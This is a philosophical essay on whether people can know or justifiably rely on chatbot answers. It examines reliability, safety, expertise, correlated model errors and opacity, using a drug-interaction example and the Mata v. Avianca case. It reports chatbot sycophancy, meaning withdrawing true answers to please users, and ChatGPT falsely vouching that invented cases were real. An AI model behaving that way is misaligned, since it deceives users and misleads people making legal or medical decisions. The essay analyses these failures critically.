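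We can separate the two ideas by comparing two batches of parachutes. In one batch, every parachute has Pritchard's flaw and nearly fails each time. In the other, one parachute in 100 lacks a vital part and never opens, while the other 99 are extremely sturdy. The engineer would care about the difference, since he could find and remove the bad ones in the second batch. But a jumper who has to take one at random, and cannot tell them apart, cares about the probability of failure, so she has no reason to prefer either batch if that probability is the same for both.

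A lottery that draws six balls from 49 has 13,983,816 possible combinations, so a man who believes that his single ticket has lost has less than one chance in 13 million of being wrong. Suppose that a newspaper misprints one football score in 100,000. Somebody who reads a score there is about 140 times as likely to be wrong as the ticket holder, yet most people would say that she knows the score and that he doesn't know he has lost. So knowledge seems to require something besides a low probability of error. Safety, the condition that a belief could not easily have been false, is a reasonable explanation, though a misprint takes only a slip of the finger, and it isn't obvious why that could happen less easily than a few balls falling differently.

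But even if the ticket holder doesn't know that he has lost, he is surely justified in being almost certain of it, and he would be foolish to spend money as if he had won. Pritchard replies to doubters that they would be appalled if a friend tore up their ticket just because of the odds. They would, but a simpler explanation is that looking up the result is easy and tearing up a winning ticket could cost them a fortune.

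Likewise, whether the woman may take both tablets depends on how likely the reply is to be wrong, how bad the interaction would be and how easily she could ask someone else. She may be justified in taking them without knowing that they are safe together. Pritchard's own list of trusted objects includes a golfer's weather app, whose forecast for the next morning could quite easily be wrong. It is sensible to rely on the app for golf, but less sensible to rely on it when taking a small boat out to sea. This suggests that appropriate reliance doesn't always require safety, and that how much it requires depends on what is at stake.

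### Whether newspapers and experts are safe

Newspapers and human experts make mistakes too, so Pritchard needs a reason why they pass his test and chatbots fail it. The lottery page passes because the newspaper takes care over it, and presumably because somebody checks the printed numbers against the official ones. A source doesn't have to be human to be checked this way. A chatbot that looked up the official result and checked its reply against it before answering might be equally safe.

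He grants that experts can be confused or dishonest, but argues that their errors differ from hallucinations because a confused expert is at least trying to be accurate and a dishonest one is saying what she believes is false. This may be true, but the cause of an error does not settle how easily it could happen. A tired pharmacist who confuses two similar drug names could easily have given the wrong answer, however sincere she is. But if any possibility of error made a source unsafe, hardly anyone would know anything from anyone else, and the 99 physicists who wrote the paper Hardwig discusses would not know their own result.

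The argument therefore needs a comparison of how easily each source goes wrong. Pritchard cites no error rates for chatbots and rests his case on the fact that hallucinations occur. One of his most vivid examples is that a system may describe an image completely wrongly after changes that no human can see. He cites 2019 work by Su and colleagues, but it studied programs that sort pictures into categories and came out three years before ChatGPT, so it is weak evidence about the chatbots people were using in late 2026.

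Newer models might still give answers that are unsafe by Pritchard's standard, even if they score highly on a test. Asking the same question in many slightly different ways would check this more directly. A tester could swap the order of the two medicines, misspell one, or put an unrelated conversation first, and see whether any version produced a false answer. If some did, the woman's true belief would depend a good deal on how she happened to phrase her question. But if a chatbot says that Paris is the capital of France however anyone asks, it probably could not easily have been wrong about that.

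A verdict on generative AI as a whole therefore seems too broad. More plausibly, some of a chatbot's answers are safe and others are not, and users often cannot tell which are which.

### Whether errors show indifference to truth

Pritchard also argues that a chatbot is never concerned with whether its answers are true, which he describes with Johan Fredrikzon's term "epistemic indifference". His evidence is that a chatbot usually withdraws an answer at once when a user points out that it is false. A deceiver would be more likely to insist, and a confused source would presumably not give in so readily. On this view, the chatbot usually gives true answers because it was trained to imitate experts, but it can easily produce false ones too.

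The quick retraction may reveal little about how the model arrived at its original answer, because chatbots also tend to fit their answers to what users appear to want, which researchers call sycophancy. Schneider describes an experiment in which researchers at the AI company Anthropic asked five models from 2022 and 2023 for feedback on arguments, mathematics and poems. They made the requests with and without a statement of what the user thought of the work, to see whether the feedback shifted to match. A model with this tendency may respond to a complaint by withdrawing a true answer as readily as a false one.

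Occasional errors don't show indifference either, since careful people make them too. Indifference also would not make a source unsafe. A pocket calculator has no concern for truth, but it could not easily be wrong about 17 times 23.

The worry still has some basis. Developers build a calculator so that its display depends on the correct sum, but a chatbot's answers depend on training that may or may not have tied them to the facts in a given subject. If human raters score answers on a subject they know little about, a convincing false answer can score as high as a true one. We therefore need to find out how closely a chatbot's answers on a given subject follow the truth. They could follow it closely even if the chatbot doesn't care about truth.

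### What counts as independent support

Pritchard thinks that a user who is alert to hallucinations, and ready to check and scrutinise answers, can end up with a safe belief. Alertness alone is not enough, because the woman knows no pharmacology and could not tell whether the reply was true however carefully she scrutinised it. The leaflet in the box would help if it lists the other medicine. Her belief would then rest mainly on the leaflet, though the chatbot would have been useful for telling her what to look up.

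It is less clear whether a good record counts as support. In *The Epistemic Cost of Opacity*, Schmidt, Putora and Fijten (2025) discuss a doctor who relies on an AI system to predict whether a patient's breast cancer will return. The doctor has evidence that the system is reliable, but he cannot see how it works or check this output. The system might also be malfunctioning, and the stakes are high. Schmidt and colleagues argue that if the doctor's belief is true, he has been lucky and so lacks knowledge.

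Their version of safety is relative to the doctor's perspective, so he may lack knowledge even when the system is working perfectly. This standard is demanding, because few doctors can personally rule out a fault in the machine that analyses their patients' blood, although the laboratory can at least run the sample again.

Robertson's *AI, Trust and Reliability* (2025) is more permissive. It defends the philosopher Baron's claim that a good record can make it appropriate to trust an AI system nobody can explain. Fan had objected that such opacity disqualifies these systems from trust. The doctor's case doesn't refute Baron, since trust can be appropriate without giving knowledge, just as the ticket holder can be justified in his near certainty. A good record justifies confidence in the next answer, provided the next question resembles the ones the system has already answered.

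### Which process to count

That proviso raises what epistemologists call the generality problem. The woman's belief came from asking a chatbot, from asking a chatbot about medicines, and from asking a chatbot about two medicines that people seldom take together. All three descriptions are correct, but the share of true answers may differ for each. A reliabilist must say which description determines whether she is justified.

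Suppose that 90% of the questions people ask a chatbot are common and that it answers 99.8% of those correctly. The other 10% are rare, and it gets 80% of them right. Out of 10,000 questions, this gives:

| Kind of question | Questions | Wrong answers | Share correct |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Common | 9,000 | 18 | 99.8% |
| Rare | 1,000 | 200 | 80% |
| All | 10,000 | 218 | 97.8% |

The company could honestly advertise that its chatbot is right 97.8% of the time. But a user who unknowingly asks a rare question has a 20% risk of getting a false answer, about nine times the overall error rate of 2.2%. Rare questions make up a tenth of all questions and produce 92% of the errors. Most users on most days get more accurate answers than advertised, which makes the problem harder to notice.

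Experience may not reveal it either. If the woman checked 50 replies to common questions, she would have about a 90% chance of finding no mistakes. That clean record would be decent evidence about common questions but almost no evidence about rare ones.

Always choosing the narrowest description doesn't solve the generality problem. That description covers only this one reply to this one question, so the process is right either 100% or 0% of the time. Every true belief would then count as justified and every false one as unjustified, which leaves no reason to talk about justification. Choosing the broadest description doesn't work either, because it ignores a difference that could put someone in hospital.

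The figure for rare questions is the better guide to how likely the woman is to be misled, because her question is in fact rare. Whether she is being reasonable is a separate question, and it depends on what she could be expected to notice. She would have an excuse for relying on the 97.8% figure if nothing suggested that her question was unusual. She would have much less of one if the pharmacist had just remarked that hardly anyone takes these two medicines together.

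Safety faces the same difficulty as reliability. A belief is safe if it could not easily have been false when formed in the same way, so its safety depends on what counts as the same way. Pritchard treats trusting generative AI as a single way of forming beliefs, so a hallucinated court case counts against the safety of a belief about aspirin. If we consider different kinds of question separately, the belief about aspirin may well be safe. A chatbot like the one in the table resembles the batch of mostly sturdy parachutes, with faulty answers scattered among sound ones.

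### Reasons the user can grasp

Internalists object that what justifies a belief must be available to the believer, so a reliable process she knows nothing about cannot justify her belief. Hila defends a version of this view for knowledge. A person has reflective knowledge if she has a justified true belief and is aware that the way she formed it is reliable. For example, someone who has followed a proof of Pythagoras' theorem can see why it must be true, while a surveyor who just applies the formula relies on other people having followed the proof.

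Hila argues that chatbots increasingly meet the reliabilist standard but not the reflective one. They pass on conclusions people have already reached, without access to the reasons behind them. If users habitually accept correct results without understanding them, the results may stay correct for a while, but fewer people will be able to explain why they are correct or notice when they no longer are.

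As an objection to the woman's belief, this would also count against believing the pharmacist, whose reasons she and most other patients wouldn't grasp either. But Hila does not require everyone to reason everything through for themselves. It is fine for commuters to cross a bridge without knowing any structural engineering, so long as engineers apply their standards properly and can revise them when they turn out to be wrong. On this view, each person has a duty to reason carefully in their own field and to keep judging how reliable their sources are in other fields.

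The complaint is therefore more serious for the pharmacist than for her customer. If the pharmacist and the people who write her reference works all start repeating a chatbot's verdicts on drug combinations, everyone may keep getting true answers while nobody in the chain has examined the evidence. That would violate Hardwig's requirement that someone at the end of the chain have the evidence. The customer's smaller fault is that she stopped judging the source.

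AlphaFold's predictions of protein structures also make it doubtful that AI systems only pass on what people already know. Hila accepts that AI can find new patterns but holds that they become knowledge only once people can explain and validate them. Reliabilists would disagree, at least about the need for explanation, because laboratory tests can give scientists good reason to believe a predicted structure before anyone understands how the program produced it.

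Schneider considers both reliabilism and a form of internalism, and concludes that chatbots satisfy neither. She mostly discusses the models available in August 2024. She doubts their reliability because they hallucinate and because nobody can follow their inner workings in detail. Hallucinations are relevant, though a list of them doesn't show how often chatbots err. A reliabilist should reject the second objection because, as Schneider herself says, people can see espresso cups perfectly well without knowing how their visual system works.

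Under Schneider's strict internalist standard, a user is justified in believing a chatbot's reply only if they can tell how it was generated, where the reasons behind it came from, that nobody had tampered with the system, and how to trace the fault if the reply was wrong. A user who can't tell these things must be confident in experts who can. Schneider thinks experts can't meet this need because even a company's own engineers understand their models only partially, outsiders often have no access to the models, and employees may feel pressure to keep quiet about defects.

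An internalist could ask for less. In the form of internalism Schneider discusses, justification consists of features of one's mind that one is aware of, and a remembered record of checked answers is such a feature. That record gives the woman a reason she can state, even if she doesn't know how the chatbot generates its text. But she let this reason lapse when she stopped checking and her questions changed.

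Replacing the model weakened it further. Evidence that a system is reliable at one time does not automatically carry over to its updated versions, even if the name stays the same. Schneider calls this the challenge of diachronic justification. Nobody retests a pharmacist every month, but a pharmacist rarely changes as suddenly as a chatbot can when its company replaces the model, and customers would probably notice if another pharmacist took over the counter. An update also makes evidence of failure out of date, so Schneider's verdict on the models of 2024 may not apply to those of late 2026.

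### Whether to treat AI as an expert

Most people are content to trust experts whose reasoning they can't follow, so perhaps they may trust a reliable AI system on the same terms. This matters a great deal to people who think an expert's verdict should replace a layperson's own reasons rather than be weighed along with them. If a chatbot has that kind of authority about medicines, the woman should believe it even when she has a hunch that it's wrong.

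In *Experts in paper, carbon and silicon*, a talk at the Collège de France, Boisseau observes that questions about deference used to concern only human experts but now seem to extend to artificial systems. She complains that people "unscrupulously" present these systems as able to make decisions and issue diagnoses. In her article *Expertise, opacity, and trust in AI systems* (2026), which PhilPeople summarises, she criticises the analogy between experts and AI systems. Defenders of the analogy point out that both are somewhat opaque to laypeople, but Boisseau denies that this makes both of them "black boxes" that deserve the same blind trust.

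Majszak and Sartori (2026), in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, reply that she has misunderstood the analogy's purpose. They argue that it is meant to show that AI can be a source of epistemic authority and trust, which does not require AI to be an expert, so her objections fail. They also think that something can be both a scientific instrument and an expert, and that AI may be a new case of this.

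Boisseau seems to be right about blind trust. The woman can't follow the pharmacist's reasoning, but other pharmacists can. Some of them examined the pharmacist before she got her licence, and a colleague who doubts her advice can ask for her grounds and look them up. Her customers' trust is blind only in that they leave the checking to others. An AI system whose reasoning nobody can follow is opaque in a more serious way. Still, Majszak and Sartori could accept this, because AI's authority might come from something other than shared opacity, such as extensive testing.

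Duede argues that belief in an instrument's reliability is justified differently from belief in an expert's, and that trust in deep learning, the technique behind chatbots, reduces to neither. This seems plausible. People trust a mercury thermometer partly because they understand why mercury rises with heat, and a pharmacist partly because of her training and her ability to explain herself. With a chatbot, users have to depend much more on tests of its answers. *The Epistemic Limits of Large Language Models* takes a curious intermediate position, that a language model can in limited circumstances be a credible expert but not a credible ordinary testifier.

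The word "expert" could also apply to a person and a machine together. In *Experts or Authorities?*, Ferrario, Facchini and Termine argue that AI systems lack the abilities that expertise requires, but that a person who has properly mastered such a system can form a hybrid agent with it, which can be both an expert and an authority. One example would be a pharmacist who used a chatbot to search for obscure drug interactions and knew which of its answers to doubt. Her customer could then trust the advice for much the same reasons as before. The woman using a chatbot alone on her phone doesn't form such a hybrid, because she can't tell which answers to doubt.

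## How people judge a source, and why the usual methods fail with chatbots

A pharmacist may know which of a chatbot's answers to doubt. Other users have to rely on the methods they already use to judge people, newspapers and websites. In *On trusting chatbots*, Magnus (2025) discusses five of these methods, which he first listed in a 2009 paper on Wikipedia. People consider whether a source has authority, sounds expert, says plausible things, is right about things they already know, and agrees with other sources.

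When an online shop's website lists a product as out of stock, Magnus believes it and acts on it, though he wouldn't be shocked to find it wrong. He asks whether a chatbot deserves even this modest trust without confirmation from elsewhere. He doesn't try to answer with an accuracy rate, because the rate would vary with the chatbot, the topic and the wording of the question, and companies keep changing their systems. His main examples come from the ChatGPT of 2023.

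### Authority

A newspaper's good reputation is evidence that it is usually right, as a licence is for a pharmacist. Magnus thinks a chatbot cannot have this kind of authority because it has a model of how people talk and write, but no model of the world they are talking about. He imagines a language model that learned chess from game records mixed with commentary and chatter. It might play decently for a while, then make an illegal move or produce an anecdote about Bobby Fischer.

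Magnus considers an objection based on an experiment by Kenneth Li and colleagues, who trained a GPT model only on written records of moves in the board game Othello and found good evidence that it had an internal representation of the board. He replies that a chatbot's training text also includes the history of the game and essays on Shakespeare's *Othello*, which could interfere. They could, but he doesn't show how much they do. The experiment also counts against his main premise, since the model received only notation and still came to represent a board. *AI and World Models* (2026) repeats the claim that language models have only "patterns of words".

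Readers give a newspaper authority because of its record, without any theory of how journalists represent the world. Some chatbots now have records too. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models without web access on 1,042 questions. On the multiple-choice questions, the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 90.5% right and the worst 57.7%, where guessing would give 25%. When the models had to write their own answers, none averaged above 0.45 on a 0-to-1 scale of agreement with an expert's answer. Answers could lose marks for omissions as well as errors, so this score isn't a percentage of true answers. But only about half of the legal norms that the models cited were correct. A model could therefore deserve some authority when it chooses among four legal rules, but very little when it names the statute.

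Magnus argued that a literature review requires looking up real publications in a database, which a language model alone does not do. Many chatbots can now search the web, which addresses part of his complaint, but they still make things up. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues that found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in legal research tools that retrieve documents before answering. Newer tools may do better.

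### Sounding expert and sounding plausible

Someone reading about particle physics can often tell whether the writer sounds like a physicist. A few people learn to write that way without understanding the subject, but most learn some physics in the process, so a person's style is evidence of what they know.

Bayes' theorem gives the strength of this evidence. Suppose a person sounds expert 80% of the time when right and 20% of the time when wrong. Hearing them sound expert then multiplies the odds that they are right by the ratio of the two figures:

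odds after = odds before × (0.80 / 0.20) = odds before × 4.

Suppose a person is four times as likely to sound expert when they are right as when they are wrong. If they were equally likely to be right or wrong beforehand, hearing them sound expert raises the odds that they are right to 4 to 1, a probability of 80%. A chatbot that has learned from expert prose might sound expert 95% of the time whether it is right or wrong. The ratio is then 0.95 / 0.95 = 1, so a probability that started at 50% stays at 50%, and one that started at 95% stays at 95%. The fluency of such a chatbot's reply is therefore no reason to trust it more or less.

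Real chatbots probably do somewhat better than this. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) tested 17 models on programming requests, some of which named software packages that don't exist, and found that the models stated two thirds of their fabrications with full confidence. Suppose they had also stated 95% of their correct answers with full confidence. If a reader initially gave an answer a 50% chance of being correct, a confident tone would raise that to 59% and a hedged one would lower it to 13%. On these assumptions, a chatbot's hedges deserve much more attention than its assurances.

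An answer's relevance to the question is also a poor guide to whether it is correct. Among the 15 models Manrique and colleagues tested, those whose written answers were most relevant tended to be less correct, with a rank correlation of −0.46. This is a comparison between models, so it doesn't show that a given model's most relevant answers are its least correct. But someone who chose a chatbot because it always seemed to answer the question might well choose a less accurate one.

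The content of an answer can also show that it is wrong. Magnus asked ChatGPT about the James-Rudner-Douglas thesis, a label that appears in only a handful of papers, including some of his own. ChatGPT once replied that the thesis was named after William James, Karl Popper and C. I. Lewis. Even a reader who knows no philosophy can see that the last two names are wrong, because they don't match the label.

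With people, plausibility can also be a reason to believe a claim, at least when little is at stake, because sincere speakers usually say when they are guessing. Magnus thinks this fails with chatbots because they cannot tell a conjecture from an assertion and so give no warning. That seems too strong even for 2023. When Magnus asked about the thesis at the start of a conversation, ChatGPT warned him that it had no information about it.

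Better models also make plausibility less useful as a test. If they stop making absurd mistakes, most of the remaining mistakes will look right. The woman with the two medicines already has this problem, since she would have found it just as plausible if the chatbot had told her not to take them together and added a sentence about the liver.

### Checking a source against what one knows

Magnus's fourth method, which he calls calibration, is to test a source on the part of a subject one knows and, if it does well, trust it on the rest. This works with people because an expert's knowledge is unlikely to end exactly where the questioner's does.

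Testing a chatbot on a familiar topic can mislead, as happened when Magnus asked ChatGPT about the James-Rudner-Douglas thesis, which is related to a much better known argument about inductive risk. ChatGPT had said that it had no information about the thesis. If Magnus asked about inductive risk first, its answer could be pretty good, but when he then asked how the thesis was related, it produced several paragraphs, often terrible ones. Someone who knew about inductive risk would have been reassured by the first answer and misled by the second. The first question also helped cause the error, because a chatbot's reply depends on the whole conversation so far.

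A user can avoid that effect by testing the chatbot in a separate conversation, and a chatbot that searched the web might find the papers and read them. The more lasting problem is that people tend to know about widely covered topics, so they test a chatbot on common questions and learn little about its answers to rare ones.

The Colombian results show how well a model's record on one task or subject predicts its performance on another. The models ranked in almost the same order on written answers as on multiple-choice questions, so the multiple-choice scores were a good guide to which model was better, though they made all the models look more reliable than they were. Average accuracy on multiple-choice questions was 81% in labour law but 71% in administrative law. The two best models scored at least 85% in most areas, so for them, more than for weaker models, a good result in one area was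 evidence of good results in others.

A question's difficulty predicts a chatbot's reliability less well than it predicts a person's. The models were less reliable on very complex questions than on those of medium complexity, but they were also less reliable on simple ones, such as whether a given norm exists or which authority is competent to act. A client who hears a lawyer explain a difficult precedent will reasonably assume that the lawyer knows which court to go to, but that inference is weaker with these models.

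### Asking more than one source

People also compare sources and believe what several of them say. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) gives the usual explanation that pooling judgments works because forecasters' errors are partly independent and tend to cancel out.

Suppose two sources each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. Both are right 81% of the time and both are wrong 1% of the time, so they agree 82% of the time. When they agree, they are right 98.8% of the time (0.81 / 0.82). If they instead share all their errors, they always agree, and their shared answer is still right only 90% of the time.

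Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard formula that also covers the cases in between. If the sources have error rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and *ρ* is the correlation between their errors, the probability that both are wrong is

*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

For two sources that are each wrong 10% of the time, this gives:

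| Correlation between errors | Both wrong | They agree | Right when they agree |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 1% | 82% | 98.8% |
| 0.25 | 3.25% | 86.5% | 96.2% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 91% | 94.0% |
| 1 | 10% | 100% | 90% |

When the two sources disagree, exactly one is right, so confidence in either should fall from 90% to 50%. A second chatbot is therefore more useful for raising doubts than for settling them. The more errors the two chatbots share, the less often they will disagree.

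Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 models on true-or-false claims, using models whose weights anyone can download. On false claims, the errors in the models' outputs had a moderate correlation of about 0.25. But the models were wrong so often that, in the worst case, 37% of the claims that two of them both accepted were false. Pairing models from different families barely helped. In one comparison, which used verdicts read from the models' internal activity, it lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted only fell from 9.8% to 8.9%. A user would probably gain more by choosing two accurate chatbots than two from different companies.

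When a question has more than two possible answers, two sources can both be wrong and still disagree, which would alert the user. Chatbots often give the same wrong answer instead. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, looked at 71 models on questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with a third by chance. More accurate models were more likely to choose the same wrong option when both were wrong, even if they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found the same trend.

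As models improve, they can be wrong together less often and still be more likely to give the same wrong answer when they are. Kim and colleagues considered only questions that both models got wrong, and found that stronger models agreed more on the wrong answer. *HalluScore* (2026) instead measured how often models hallucinate on the same questions. It found that stronger models such as GPT-5 had fewer hallucinations and more distinctive ones, but models that rarely hallucinate also have fewer hallucinations that could overlap with those of other models.

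How often different models make the same error also depends on the kind of error. In code written in the programming language Rust, *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (2026) found that 55% of invented module names came from more than one model, but only 25% of other invented names did. The paper suggests the module errors come from gaps in the training data, which different models may have in common. In forecasting, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. It compares this with 0.1 to 0.3 among people, but the human range comes from earlier research, so the comparison is rough.

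Asking more chatbots has limits too. In the Colombian test, a majority vote of all 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, which was worse than the best single model but better than 11 of the 15. Manrique and colleagues conclude that voting doesn't help, but it would have helped a user who didn't know which model was best.

Taking a vote among models cannot produce the right answer when every model is wrong. Chen (2026) found in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* that 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, all failed on 17 of 330 mathematics problems (5.2%). On graduate-level science questions that models had to answer in their own words, the joint failure rate was 12.7%. A few such failures may be mistakes in the answer key, since Manrique and colleagues found a faulty question in their own test.

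Asking one chatbot the same question repeatedly mostly measures how consistent it is. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed an exercise in which 53 participants put difficult science questions to OpenAI models 50 times each. GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of cases, and was wrong in 48% of those. A smaller model that reasoned step by step did better, but was still wrong in 28% of its high-agreement cases. Because the questions were difficult and GPT-4.1 is now an old model, these figures are not error rates for ordinary use in late 2026.

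Agreement between chatbots is some evidence that an answer is right, but much weaker evidence than a user would assume if they thought of the chatbots as separate experts. *Learning to Trust the Crowd* (2026) concludes that agreement between models carries some signal but is neither necessary nor sufficient for being right. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) uses agreement among independently trained models both to select answers and to decide when to give none. Magnus goes further than this evidence supports when he says that someone who consults several chatbots is little better off than someone who consults one.

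He also asks why anyone who is going to consult traditional sources should bother with a chatbot. One answer is that finding the right source is often harder than reading it. The woman might not know which part of a long leaflet matters until the chatbot names the type of interaction to look for.

### Asking the chatbot to confirm itself

Asking a chatbot to check its own answer gives the least independent second opinion. Judge Castel's 2023 order in *Mata v. Avianca* describes a famous example. Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca over an injury on a flight, and Avianca argued that he had sued too late. One of his lawyers, Steven Schwartz, needed precedents against that argument, but his firm's research service had limited access to federal cases. He turned to ChatGPT, which he had never used before and assumed was "like a super search engine".

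Schwartz asked a chatbot for cases that supported his argument, and it produced fake ones. His colleague Peter LoDuca signed the filing without reading any of them, because he had worked with Schwartz for more than 25 years and relied on him. This was the kind of chain of trust Hardwig describes, except that nobody at the end of it had any evidence.

Schwartz asked ChatGPT whether one of the cases, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, was real, what its source was, and whether the other cases were fake, according to Hinshaw & Culbertson's *New York Lawyer Who Cited Non-Existent Cases Generated by ChatGPT*. ChatGPT replied that the cases were real and that he could find them in legal databases such as Westlaw and LexisNexis, though it had not looked in either. Its assurance was no evidence that the cases existed, because whatever had led it to produce them could just as easily lead it to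 vouch for them.

The court's order casts doubt on the common story that the chatbot's reassurance fooled Schwartz. His first affidavit suggested he had asked before relying on the cases in court. In a later declaration, he said he had asked only after the judge threatened sanctions, when he already suspected the truth, and that the answer confirmed his suspicion. Castel treated the shifting accounts as evidence of bad faith.

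Schwartz had also looked for *Varghese* himself and couldn't find it. This was evidence that the case was fake, but his mistaken idea of what ChatGPT was kept him from accepting it. He supposed that the case might be unpublished or hard to get, and told the court, "I just never thought it could be made up." Even after Avianca's lawyers reported that they couldn't find the cases either, he and LoDuca did not withdraw them.

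Style also misled him. He said the case names, judges and detailed legal analysis had looked authentic. Castel, who knew how appeals courts write, called the analysis in *Varghese* "gibberish" and noted that the opinion mixed up its plaintiffs and ended abruptly. He fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000, but said that using a reliable AI tool is not inherently improper.

A chatbot with web search could answer Schwartz's question properly by looking the case up. Its answer would then rest partly on the database, and he could check it independently by reading the case. Many people evidently still don't make that check. In December 2025, Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* reported an estimated 712 decisions worldwide about AI-invented material, about 90% of them from that year. The figure came from a database kept by the law lecturer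 Damien Charlotin, which listed 1,398 by early May 2026. More people were using chatbots and courts had learned to look for invented cases, so the growth doesn't show that chatbots were getting worse.

### The comparison with Wikipedia

People once had similar worries about Wikipedia. In 2006 a *New York Times* article asked whether readers could judge a Wikipedia entry credible without knowing its author. Most people now use Wikipedia without worrying much about this, so perhaps they will get used to chatbots too.

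Magnus grants that people partly got over their worries about Wikipedia, but he points out that Wikipedia also changed. It has its own culture and explicit policies, and its editors tightened the policies to make misinformation harder to insert. Readers can also see an article's past versions and the arguments over them, and when someone corrects an error, later readers see the corrected text.

Chatbot companies correct errors too, but users can rarely tell how much a correction has fixed. Magnus observes that when a chatbot stops giving a notorious wrong answer, it may have improved in general, or the company may have fixed only that answer. The same error could return when someone words the question differently. Magnus doubts that anyone knows what changes would do for chatbots what Wikipedia's policies did for Wikipedia, or that the companies would want to make them. Outside the companies,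 published tests and Charlotin's database help by putting errors on public record, but they don't correct the chatbots.

### How much Magnus shows

Magnus concludes that chatbots undermine many of the familiar methods, so it is unclear how people should decide when to believe them. He acknowledges that this does not prove chatbots cannot be trusted, since there may be other methods and people can combine the ones they have. His arguments support this conclusion, though the methods still work fairly well for finding reasons to doubt an answer. An absurd claim, a hedge or a second chatbot that disagrees should each make a user less confident.

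He goes further and says a chatbot is not the sort of thing that could be an authority. That conclusion depends on his claim that chatbots have no model of the world, which the Othello experiment weakens.

He ends by adapting a rule from Harry Collins, that people should not trust chatbots unless they have a reason they can explain clearly. Reductionists about testimony would accept this rule, but reliabilists would not. The failure of the five methods doesn't settle their disagreement, because it shows only that users have trouble finding out whether a chatbot is reliable. A good published test of the model the woman uses, on questions like hers, would give her a reason she could explain, but a high score on Colombian law would give her very little reason to trust its answers about her tablets.

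## Why the workings and sources of an answer are hard to check

A published test compares a chatbot's answers with correct ones but doesn't cover how the chatbot produced them. The woman with the two medicines might prefer to check how the chatbot arrived at her answer, much as she could ask which reference work a pharmacist had used. Several separate obstacles make this hard, and removing one would leave the others in place.

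### Secrecy, changes and complexity

Some obstacles are commercial. Koskinen (2023), in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, gives the example of a loan applicant who can't find out how a bank's program judged her because the bank won't disclose its algorithms. Many chatbot companies similarly don't release their models' weights, the internal numbers that training adjusts, and say little about the text they trained on.

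Commercial arrangements can affect which sources an answer draws on. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026) describes a test of six chatbots on questions taken from that day's BBC News reports. Grok 4 cited a BBC page in 28.5% of its responses, GPT-5 in 0.2% and Claude 4.5 Sonnet in none. The BBC tries to stop AI companies from copying its pages without permission. The difference therefore probably reflects how far each company complies as well as how good its search is, but a user could not tell this from the answers.

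Companies also change their systems without telling users. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* says that its test results may change as companies update their models. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks and examined the answers to 22 of the questions by hand. Many answers were accurate, but some presented outdated information as current, and a handful were clearly inconsistent. Chatbots usually choose their words partly at random, so a user can't tell whether an inconsistent answer came from a change to the system or from chance.

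The last obstacle, epistemic opacity, would remain even if the companies disclosed everything. Humphreys (2009) defined it for scientific computer simulations in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*. A process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if she does not then know every element of it that bears on whether its result is right. It is *essentially* opaque to her if, given her nature, she could not know them all. The pharmacist's reasoning is opaque to her customer only in the first sense, because the customer could study pharmacology.

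A chatbot's computation is opaque in the second sense. Suppose a model has 100 billion weights and produces a fragment of text by using each weight once, in one multiplication and one addition. A person doing one operation per second would need more than 6,000 years to reproduce a single fragment.

Humphreys seems too optimistic in an earlier book, where he suggests that speed is the root of the problem and that a computation would become transparent if it were slow enough for a human to examine each step. He himself quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg, who observed that a computer could follow every molecule in a glass of water and leave us with only "a mountain of computer tape", in which we could not recognise turbulence or temperature. Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, also argues that Humphreys's definition is too narrow. Someone who had checked all 200 billion operations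 would know that the computer had made no arithmetic errors, but not whether the reply about the medicines depended on a pharmacologist's verdict or on how people usually write about painkillers.

Publishing the weights would therefore solve only part of the problem. Anyone with enough computing power could test the model on questions the company had never tried, and could keep a copy that no update would change. But the weights don't include a list of the documents the model learned from, or the search engine and hidden instructions that shape a finished chatbot's answers. Even with the weights public, a person couldn't follow 100 billion numbers.

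### Whether anyone can answer for the result

Opacity alone can't make a source unacceptable, because we can't access many of our own brain processes either, as Crooked Timber (2026) points out. Koskinen's objection is more specifically to opaque AI in science. She starts with Hardwig's observation that scientists depend on colleagues whose work they can't check, as when a biologist relies on a statistician's analysis. Koskinen argues that this reliance is acceptable because the statistician can be held responsible for the analysis. The statistician has to keep records that other experts can inspect, and reviewers and colleagues watch for carelessness and fraud. The statistician also makes judgments that no formula settles, such as how many false alarms to accept to miss fewer real effects, and the biologist has to trust the statistician to make them acceptably.

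A scientist who doesn't know how her microscope works is trusting the people who designed it, who do understand it. When an AI system is essentially opaque, even its designers don't know everything relevant to how it works. Scientists then depend on the system as they would on a colleague, but nobody can take full, informed responsibility for what it produces.

Koskinen illustrates the danger with a 2018 experiment by Tom Brown and colleagues. They printed a small, psychedelic patch that made image-recognition programs label a picture a toaster, whatever else it showed. A scientist would probably notice if her program labeled a seagull a toaster. She might miss a less absurd mistake, and no one could tell her all the circumstances in which such mistakes occur.

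The philosopher Andy Clark thinks that a tool can become part of a person's mind, and that people needn't monitor it any more than they monitor their own memory. Koskinen replies that science doesn't accept private mental processes as justification. Historians, for example, don't take recollections at face value, because they know how memory fails. A scientist can get an idea in any way, but then has to justify it publicly with reasons that don't depend on how the idea came about. When the output of an opaque system is itself the evidence, there may be no separate justification.

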